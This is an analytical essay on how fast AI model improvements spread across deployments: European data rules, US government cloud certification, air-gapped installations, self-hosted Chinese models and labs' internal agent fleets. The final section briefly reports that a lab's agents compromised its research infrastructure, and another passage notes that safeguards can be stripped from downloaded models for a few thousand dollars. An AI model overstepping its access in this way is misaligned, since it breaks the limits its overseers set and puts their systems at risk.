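None of these rules would stop a company from releasing a better learning algorithm in Europe if it had developed the algorithm without personal data. The underlying models can reach Europe without delay, as GPT-5 and GPT-6 did when they were released worldwide. But the provider might ship the algorithm and leave it switched off in Europe until its lawyers had checked how it used people's data.

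Even ChatGPT's memory, a simple kind of siloed learning, reached European subscribers 29 days late. When OpenAI extended a lighter version to free users in June 2025, it turned the feature on automatically for people elsewhere who already used memory, but Europeans had to opt in, according to The Decoder (2025). Requiring users to opt in can keep usage lower long after a feature launches.

Pooling faces the longest delay. Meta could not train on European posts for 11 months, though it could still train on posts from other regions. An accounting model that learned only from firms outside Europe would miss much about German tax returns and French payroll, but most of what it learned about matching invoices would still be useful in Europe. European firms could then benefit from pooled learning before they contributed to it.

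The type of account may affect availability more than the country does. If a provider followed the pattern of Dots, an accounting firm in Munich with a business plan could get a learning agent on the first day, while a freelance bookkeeper in the same city waited two months for the consumer version. If the wait were closer to the median of almost four months, the freelancer would miss a jump that took only days or weeks elsewhere. But their agent would probably come with everything the model had learned in the meantime.

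## Government clouds and disconnected installations

A private accounting firm can start using a better agent on the day its provider releases it. A US federal agency usually needs the service to pass a security review first, and it may need a version that runs in a separate government cloud. Some defense networks have no connection to the provider. Companies that download a model and run it on their own machines get no updates unless they install them. Government and self-hosting customers will probably be among the last to receive a fleet-wide improvement and the least likely to contribute to one.

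### How a model enters a US government cloud

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services for federal agencies. It has traditionally rated them low, moderate or high, depending on how much harm a breach could do. Moderate covers controlled but unclassified information, and high requires more than 410 security controls. Each agency then decides whether to authorize a service for its own use, but can reuse the evidence from FedRAMP's review.

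On the Defense Department's own scale of impact levels, levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified work and level 6 covers secret information. Microsoft's Azure Government meets FedRAMP High and levels 4 and 5. Its Azure Government Secret meets level 6 and is air-gapped, with no connection to public networks. Amazon runs a separate cloud, AWS GovCloud, for sensitive unclassified work, while Google uses the same infrastructure for government and commercial customers.

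Under FedRAMP's older process, a provider needed an agency to sponsor it and had to describe its security controls at length. According to the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), a faster route called FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, does not require a sponsor. It relies on measurements of how a service runs, and OpenAI (2026) says some of this checking is automated.

Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that more than 17 months passed before any product earned a full certification under 20x, the faster route. FedRAMP now uses classes A to D, with C closest to the old moderate level. The search company Perplexity earned the first full Class C certification in the autumn of 2026. ChatGPT had a pilot version of the same certification, and nearly 100 other products, including one from Anthropic, had started the process.

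In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) also created a priority list for AI assistants whose providers could meet the 20x requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list and was expected to finish at the low level by early November, but at the end of December GSA still expected the first three authorizations in January.

To get on the list, a provider also had to guarantee that anything a model learned from a customer's data would stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise, which is almost exactly siloed learning. Under this condition, an accounting agent could learn from a federal agency's books, but the provider could pool the results only with the agency's permission.

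### How long agencies wait for a new model

The table shows the time from a model's general release to its arrival in a service for US government customers. The dates in the first three rows come from *Frontier AI models reach government faster than ever* (2026), a compilation on a personal website, so they are less certain than the others.

| Model | General release | Government service | Available there | Lag |
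|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Azure Government | 6 February 2024 at the earliest | At least 329 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23 May 2024 | Google Cloud, with FedRAMP High | March 2025 | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | AWS GovCloud | 31 October 2024 | 133 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AWS GovCloud | 10 November 2025 | 42 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 30 June 2026 | 33 days |
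| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | 10 July 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 24 August 2026 | 46 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | Azure Government | 9 September 2026 | 62 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 1 September 2026 | 0 days |

The lag shrank greatly in 2025 and 2026. The Claude rows are the fairest comparison because they all concern the same cloud, where the wait fell from more than four months to zero. The GovCloud dates come from AWS (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 and from AI Radar's *Claude Opus 4.8 is now available in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026) for Opus 4.8. AWS (2026) announced Fable 5.1 for GovCloud and for its ordinary customers on the same day.

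The wait for a new model can depend heavily on the supplier, as it did with GPT-5.6. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered the models to federal customers a day after the general release, under its existing authorization. FedRAMP certifies the cloud service, so OpenAI didn't need a new certification for each model. Amazon's government customers waited more than six weeks for the two smaller models. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced them without the flagship, Sol. Azure Government got all three after two months, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026).

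Microsoft began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers of its commercial cloud six days before Azure Government received GPT-5.6. In April 2026 the newest model in Microsoft's list for Azure Government was a version of GPT-5.1 from the previous November, while agencies could already use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's own service. *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024; updated August 2026) warns that when or whether new services will arrive there can't be entirely predicted or assured.

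Agencies may have to wait to use a model after it becomes available. GPT-5.4 arrived in GovCloud on 3 June 2026, and an AWS newsletter (2026) reported its FedRAMP High and Defense Department approvals later that month. The Department of Health and Human Services gave its staff GPT-5.6 in late July, some weeks after OpenAI made it available to federal customers. The table also leaves out models that never arrived, such as Claude 2.

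Government customers can lose an old model sooner than commercial customers. Microsoft retired the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in Azure Government on 31 March 2026, but some customers of its commercial cloud could keep it until October. An agency that had pinned that version had to replace it up to six months earlier than a private firm.

### When governments get a model first

Some government customers get AI capabilities that ordinary firms can't buy. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Forrester listed the US government among those with access, along with approved biology researchers and partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing security flaws. Most other customers could use only Fable 5. About 50 Glasswing partners had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April, two months before the public got Fable 5.

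OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-5.6. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, 13 days before the general release. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, only partners that the US government had approved could take part. The government therefore had some control over who got the model early, though the partners weren't necessarily government agencies.

Since September 2026, OpenAI has also promised every verified government body half-price access to Daybreak Blue, its advanced service for defending against cyberattacks (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). A government region can get ordinary software first too. For example, GovCloud was the first part of Amazon's cloud to offer GPT-5.4 in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool.

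Early access depends on good relations with the provider. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) describes a continuing legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use of Claude. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 during a supply chain dispute with Anthropic, according to a Nextgov/FCW headline linked from Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

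If an AI company considered a new learning algorithm dangerous, it might give the algorithm to a few approved users first, as happened with Mythos. Security rules would still stagger the improvement, but a government cyber-defense agency could have a learning agent months before the 1,000 accounting firms did.

### Carrying updates into an air-gapped network

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs on hardware in the customer's own data center. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version on 27 August 2025. The product is authorized for US Secret and Top Secret work. WWT, a technology company that republished Google's description of the product, says that organizations that had to keep their data on site were previously limited to open-source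 models and usually had to assemble the system themselves.

Google can't push an update across an air gap. Someone has to obtain the new release outside the network, check it, bring it in on a storage device or through a controlled transfer point, and install it. Google (2024) told customers to upgrade every node, or machine, in the system to get all the security fixes in the release of 8 March 2024.

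That release was version 1.9.11. Google (2025) dates version 1.9.21 to 9 January 2025, so the company published about one release a month. Google updated its smaller air-gapped appliance less often. It released version 1.0.4 on 27 March 2026 (Google, 2026) and version 1.0.6 on 13 July (Google, 2026), two updates in three and a half months. These dates are for the whole system's software, so new Gemini models may arrive less often.

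Each release of the appliance's software is already somewhat old when it comes out. The operating system image was 30 days old in the January 2025 release and 69 days old in the March 2026 release.

Customers also have reason to be careful with upgrades. Google later fixed a fault that could lose the passphrase for a machine's encrypted disk during an upgrade. The machine then wouldn't restart, and someone had to set it up again by hand. In a classified building, that repair may have to wait for a technician with the right clearance.

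Suppose a defense ministry runs the accounting agent on such a network, and Google finishes a much better learning algorithm the day after a monthly release. The ministry would receive the algorithm in the next release, a month later. If it then spent a month testing the release, its agent would start learning with the new algorithm roughly two months after everyone else's. From then on, the agent could train on the ministry's books every night, but only with the chips already in the building.

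Much less information travels in the other direction. The fix for the encrypted disks also added billing and metering entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the system has to count customers' use of that model. The ministry could export those counts without including any prompts. Google also sells a connected version of the product, which works with its online monitoring service. In September 2025, Google (2025) listed some measurements that the service was not capturing, which suggests it was meant to collect them routinely.

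The ministry could in theory contribute to pooled learning by exporting changes to the model's weights, but those changes can reveal the training text, as the attack on the Gboard-style keyboard model showed. Security officials would therefore have to treat an adapter trained on secret records as potentially secret, and would probably refuse to release it.

Air-gapped customers sometimes get new models quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached Amazon's Top Secret cloud in January 2025, almost seven months after its release, according to AWS News Feed (2025). A year later, Microsoft announced GPT-5.2 for its Secret and Top Secret government clouds about five weeks after the model's public release (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret*, 2026). Those classified clouds had GPT-5.2 while the unclassified Azure Government was still on GPT-5.1. Microsoft says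 it sped up the release because of demand from national security customers. In August, though, Sanfilippo still listed GPT-5.2 as a recent addition to the classified clouds, so these customers may receive new models infrequently, even if the models arrive soon after release.

### Sovereign clouds outside the United States

A sovereign cloud is one that a country or organization can control itself, with its data and often its machines inside its own borders. Foreign governments are among the customers for Google's disconnected product. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, but it doesn't identify which are using the air-gapped version and which are testing the connected one.

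Disconnected installations offer customers more secure access to a model as well as control over their data. The US government's order of June 2026 left customers everywhere without Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A copy running on a disconnected network in Singapore would be much harder to switch off. The owner might lose support and future versions, but the installed copy could keep working.

The same independence would slow the spread of improvements across the whole fleet. A country that wanted to stop anyone in Washington or California from changing its tax agency's agent overnight would have to inspect and install every improvement itself, though it could choose to do so quickly if the improvement were large enough.

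### Companies that run downloaded models

Companies have begun to use the term "sovereign AI" too. Forlini reports that it can mean owning the chips, setting up a private cloud, or downloading an open model and running it there. Anthropic's data retention rule of June 2026 pushed some firms in this direction, as did fears that AI companies learn from their customers in less obvious ways than training. Rob Gregory, security chief at the consulting firm Optiv, told Forlini that companies that do this are "trading control for responsibility". They need more technical skill and may give up the best performance in areas like coding and financial analysis.

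Many of the leading downloadable models are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of these models. The investigation found that the models were already widely used but hard to track, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs wanted to restrict Chinese AI, so they had reason to emphasize its spread, but the companies' own accounts are more specific.

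Airbnb told investigators that it ran customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models helped Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarized roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Many of these may have been small projects, since $5,000 is a low threshold. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) mentions customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor.

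Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. Alibaba therefore doesn't automatically receive Airbnb's conversations and can't replace the model overnight. In practice, these copies are outside any provider's fleet, so they won't contribute to a shared pool or receive a forced update. Their owners can keep them for as long as the license allows.

Moving to a better model can still take time. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. If DoorDash had built its software closely around that model, it would have to test and adapt everything connected to the model.

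### Installing a published learning method

Unlike most customers of a hosted model, a firm that runs its own copy can change the weights. If researchers published a much better learning algorithm, the firm could install it without waiting for a provider. Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day would add up to about 29 million a year, and it could use them to improve its copy of Qwen if it had permission to use the guests' data. Fortune (2026) reports that Harvey, a legal AI company, recently built its own model on the Chinese model Kimi K3, so some firms already have the necessary skills.

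An accounting firm could hire someone to do the same. It would need records of its agent's work, enough chips for training, and tests to catch an agent that had learned something wrong. The House committees warn that somebody could strip the safeguards from the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That low cost suggests an ordinary business could also afford to make small changes to a downloaded model.

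Publishing a learning algorithm could therefore make it available to thousands of organizations at once, without a contract or any customer data. The improvement would be uneven because each organization would have to install the method and train its own copy. A company with skilled engineers might finish in a week, while others might wait for a software supplier to turn the method into a product.

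This depends on somebody publishing the method, and an AI company that had solved continual learning would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret, at least for a while. The House report gives one indication of how long competitors might take to catch up. In September 2026, an American AI company found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had come out five months earlier. A learning algorithm might take more or less time than that to reproduce.

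Downloaded models could also gain some of what a hosted fleet learns if developers train them on the fleet's answers. The committees write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs and copy their abilities. If a pooled accounting model became very good at closing books, a developer could train a downloadable model on its answers. Firms that had never joined the pool could then run that model on their own machines and get some of the pooled model's skills.

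Owners can't count on receiving such models forever. The committees report that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A firm could keep its current copy but might have to find another source for the next model.

### How much AI use happens in these settings

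The best figures on government use measure how many people have access. OpenAI says more than 1 million government employees had access to ChatGPT by September 2026, and its latest agreement makes about 23 million federal, state, local and tribal workers eligible. These figures equal 0.2 and 4.6 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

Those percentages are a poor measure of the volume of work. A single AI agent processing tax forms could use far more computing power than a thousand employees who occasionally ask a question. FedRAMP says it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the products in its 20x pilot, and classified use is even harder to measure.

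Many downloaded models leave no sales record. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use wouldn't show up in the developers' revenue. The most widely quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models hosted by many companies. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese models overtook American ones there in February 2026 and were handling more than four times as many tokens by July.

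*ARY News' Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* cites a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz that found the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent within a few months in 2025. But Cheng says Chinese models barely registered on OpenRouter for most of the second half of 2025. The two accounts may cover different periods or count usage differently, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on either alone.

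OpenRouter's numbers don't measure global use, despite the ARY News headline, because they exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and every model that a firm runs on its own machines. Firms that use Chinese models through OpenRouter still rely on somebody else to host them, so a high share for those models doesn't mean that firms are disconnecting from providers. Airbnb told CNBC that its AI work ran mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese ones was "limited".

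## How much of a fleet could improve at once

The delays in these cases range from hours to years, and their total effect depends on what share of the model's copies faces each one. Providers don't publish these shares, but a rough calculation with assumed values still shows which assumptions matter most.

Suppose a provider releases a much better model today. The estimate below divides the copies now running into three channels. All the figures are assumptions, chosen to roughly match the delays seen so far.

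| Channel | Share of running copies | When they switch |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps and model names that follow the newest version | 40% | All within a week |
| Businesses pinned to a snapshot | 45% | Evenly over 12 months |
| Regulated and disconnected use | 15% | Evenly over 3 years |

The three-year period favors the objection, because some US government services now get new models within two months. After six months, the new model has reached all of the first channel, half of the pinned businesses and a sixth of the rest:

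40 + 45 × 6/12 + 15 × 6/36 = 65 per cent

The next table repeats the calculation for other dates and other assumptions.

| Assumptions | After a week | After six months | After two years | Half the fleet reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 41% | 65% | 95% | After about 10 weeks |
| Every pinned firm waits the full 12 months | 40% | 43% | 95% | After 12 months |
| Half the pinned firms switch in the first month, the rest over the next 11 | 45% | 75% | 95% | After about 2 weeks |
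| Business-heavy provider (20, 65 and 15%) | 21% | 55% | 95% | After about 5 months |
| Consumer-heavy provider (70, 20 and 10%) | 70% | 82% | 97% | Within a week |

The original assumptions do not produce a fleet-wide jump, but a modest change in how pinned firms behave would produce one. The regulated and disconnected channel hardly affects the result until the second year.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives a reason to expect early switching. He argues that a truly capable agent would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read a company's files in minutes and would be a copy of an agent already known to be good.

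### Replacing the assumed shares

The business-heavy row is partly based on Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, which reports that enterprise clients provide 80 per cent of Anthropic's business. That figure is treated here as a share of running copies, with 15 per cent for regulated and disconnected use and the remaining 65 per cent for pinned firms. This probably overstates pinning, since many employees use Claude through an app instead of requesting a dated snapshot.

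OpenAI and Google have far more consumers than Anthropic. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 36.6 per cent of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 per cent Gemini and 5.4 per cent Claude. These figures count people, so a person who asks one question a month counts as much as an engineer who runs agents all day. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues' *The Shift to Agentic AI* reports that more than 10 per cent of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. A provider with mostly consumer accounts could therefore still have mostly business copies, and the consumer-heavy row remains a guess.

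### What a training ban costs

Training bans don't delay the new model, but they leave the provider with less experience to train it on. A common way to describe the value of experience is a power law:

errors = c × n^(−a)

Here n is the amount of experience, c is a constant, and a is an exponent that sets how quickly errors fall. Suppose a is 0.1 and customers withhold 80 per cent of the data. The provider then has a fifth as much experience, so errors rise by a factor of 5^0.1, or about 1.17. An accounting agent that would have made 100 mistakes a month makes 117. Anthropic would also lose 80 per cent of its data if businesses accounted for the same share of its data as of its revenue and all of them refused to share it.

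That seems like a small drawback, but with such a low exponent, pooling also achieves little. Halving the errors would take 1,024 times as much experience. The table shows a pooled agent's errors as a percentage of those of an agent that learned at one firm, assuming all 1,000 firms do the same kind of work and contribute equally.

| Exponent | All 1,000 firms share | 200 firms share | Extra errors caused by the ban |
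|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 59% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 20% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 7% | 124% |

With a steeper exponent, a ban prevents more improvement, but the remaining 200 firms also improve more. At an exponent of 0.5, they still cut errors by about 93 per cent compared with learning alone. The objection's premise about refusals is therefore weaker than it looks if the firms that share do the same work as those that refuse.

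Sherpa.ai's federated-learning test gives a rough idea of realistic exponents. Training at just one of its five simulated institutions used about a fifth of the data and led to errors that were 31 per cent higher than with pooled training on the medical questions and 141 per cent higher on the financial ones. Those results imply exponents of about 0.17 and 0.55, which are approximate because the institutions had unequal amounts of data.

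There is less evidence from deployed agents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studied agents that learned from feedback while their weights stayed frozen. On 24 of its tasks, most of them very hard, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 96 attempts without stored lessons and in 22 with them. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 successes to 19. This suggests that feedback can help a great deal even without retraining, but comparing some lessons with none doesn't show how much another lesson helps an agent that already has many. *Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, argues that ignoring such feedback leaves "performance on the table indefinitely", but doesn't estimate the loss. Cursor's live training of Composer 1.5 improved most of its measures by only 2 or 3 per cent.

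A fast-growing provider may also make up for lost data quickly. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If training data grew at the same rate, a provider that lost 80 per cent of it would be about six months behind.

### What the thousandth copy learns

Patel expects diminishing returns from adding more copies. In his example, each of the first 1,000 agents working as consultants learns a lot, and each of the next 1,000 learns less. He doubts that the millionth would often see something important that the other 999,999 had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of copies.

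He also expects competitors to copy the first partial version of continual learning quickly, and thinks human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Each version could still spread quickly, but the whole gain would be split across releases.

Many jobs, however, have a long tail of rare problems. Suppose an unusual tax dispute comes up once in 10,000 monthly closings. One firm has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it in a year, while a pool of 200 firms has a 21 per cent chance and a pool of 1,000 has a 70 per cent chance. An assistant can manage without this experience if it passes anything unfamiliar to a bookkeeper, but an agent that replaces the bookkeeper needs it, so the last few rare cases may matter out of proportion to their number.

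Adding copies can bring diminishing returns even in a job with a long tail of rare problems. For example, an agent might fail only on problem types that no copy has met before. If the tenth most common type comes up about 8 per cent as often as the most common, and frequencies keep falling that slowly, errors decline roughly as n^(−0.1), where n is the number of copies. If the tenth comes up only 1 per cent as often, errors decline as n^(−0.5). Errors fall more slowly when the tail is longer. In the long-tailed job, going from 1,000 copies to a million would still halve the errors, but losing 80 per cent of the copies at random would raise them by only 17 per cent.

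### Skills found only in the withheld data

The power law assumes that all experience is interchangeable. That assumption fails if the only firms with foreign subsidiaries and complicated mergers are the ones that refuse to share their data.

Suppose such work makes up a tenth of what customers ask the agent to do. With everyone's data, the agent gets 5 per cent of all tasks wrong. The ban raises errors on ordinary work to 5.9 per cent, using the exponent of 0.1. On the special work, the agent has no relevant experience and gets 40 per cent wrong. The overall error rate is then

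0.9 × 5.9 + 0.1 × 40 = 9.3 per cent

Errors are 86 per cent higher than with the full pool, instead of 17 per cent, and more data from ordinary firms wouldn't reduce the errors in the special work.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks most of the economy resembles this case. Programmers have left a huge public record of the work itself, but for most jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples, and in his view simulations can't supply them, because nobody knows how customers and competitors will react until they do. AI companies would have to deploy their models widely and persuade customers to share the results. Reed concludes that companies holding such data have more bargaining power than they realize.

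Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess. Providers can also buy records or hire experts. The firms that refuse keep their own experience, so they could still use private adapters to train their agents for the special work. The ban would mainly hurt a firm that had just bought its first foreign subsidiary and had no experience of its own.

### Shipping the algorithm or pooling the results

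Pooling the agents' experience takes longer than shipping an algorithm, because the provider has to collect the experience, merge it, test the result and send it out. Beren Millidge suggested a version of pooling to Patel, in which specialized agents work and the provider periodically trains what they have learned back into a shared model.

The next table assumes a month of collection, two weeks of merging and testing, the original 40, 45 and 15 per cent split, and an exponent of 0.3. All dates are counted from the algorithm's release.

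| | Shipping the algorithm | Pooling what was learned |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet reached after a week | 41% | 0% |
| Fleet reached after six months | 65% | 59% |
| Fleet reached after two years | 95% | 94% |
| Errors, compared with an agent learning at one firm | 100% | 13% if all share; 20% if 80% of data is withheld |
| Effect of a training ban | None, if customers allow private learning | 62% more errors than with everyone's data |

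The 100 per cent figure for shipping the algorithm represents the error rate of an agent that already has the new algorithm and learns at one firm. That rate could be far below today's, so the figure doesn't mean that nothing has improved. A sudden gain in the first week has to come from the algorithm or from training the provider did before release. Pooling can add a large gain later, and a training ban makes that gain smaller.

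### The laboratory's own agents

An AI company's own staff also use its models, often before anyone else. The company doesn't need a customer's permission to train on its staff's work, and it can switch its internal agents to a new model as soon as it trusts the model enough. The estimates above exclude these internal agents.

OpenAI's internal fleet is growing quickly. In October 2026, its agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, that would be 5,700 agent workdays a day. A thousand accounting firms running one agent each for eight hours would total 1,000. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In mid-August the figure was just over $600, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That increase fits the monthly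 doubling described in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

The agents also succeed more often. The table shows The Rundown AI's figures for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. Performance also varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed at 75 per cent of coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgment, but said Codex had helped produce key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

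Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before its public release, as Patel points out, and this gave the company a substantial head start. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph that the April preview scored about 8 points higher on a general capability index than Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

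Such a gap lowers the estimate for customers. If the count starts when the laboratory begins using a model, and the public release comes four months later, the new model has reached no ordinary customers after a week and 48 per cent of the fleet, rather than 65 per cent, after six months. The laboratory has had those four months to use the model for its own research before any customer's pin or approval process matters.

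Safety problems can slow the internal fleet. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks. The computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the affected research fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the restrictions slowed research as a whole less than they slowed work on Astra.

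AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to keep using their models this way. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The Rundown AI reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" meant that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The research organization METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup.

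Anthropic estimated that staff productivity gains would have to be roughly ten times larger than it had observed to double the company's overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a much smaller gain would be enough, and guesses that progress would double if staff could work about five times as fast.

Faster AI research might lead to a better learning algorithm, but it wouldn't teach the accounting agent how 1,000 firms close their books. Reed doubts that researchers could even tell which algorithm was best without testing it on a wide range of real problems. An AI company has some ordinary office work. According to Johnston and colleagues, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The company could test a learning agent on its own contracts and accounts,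 but that would show only how well the agent learned at one unusual company.
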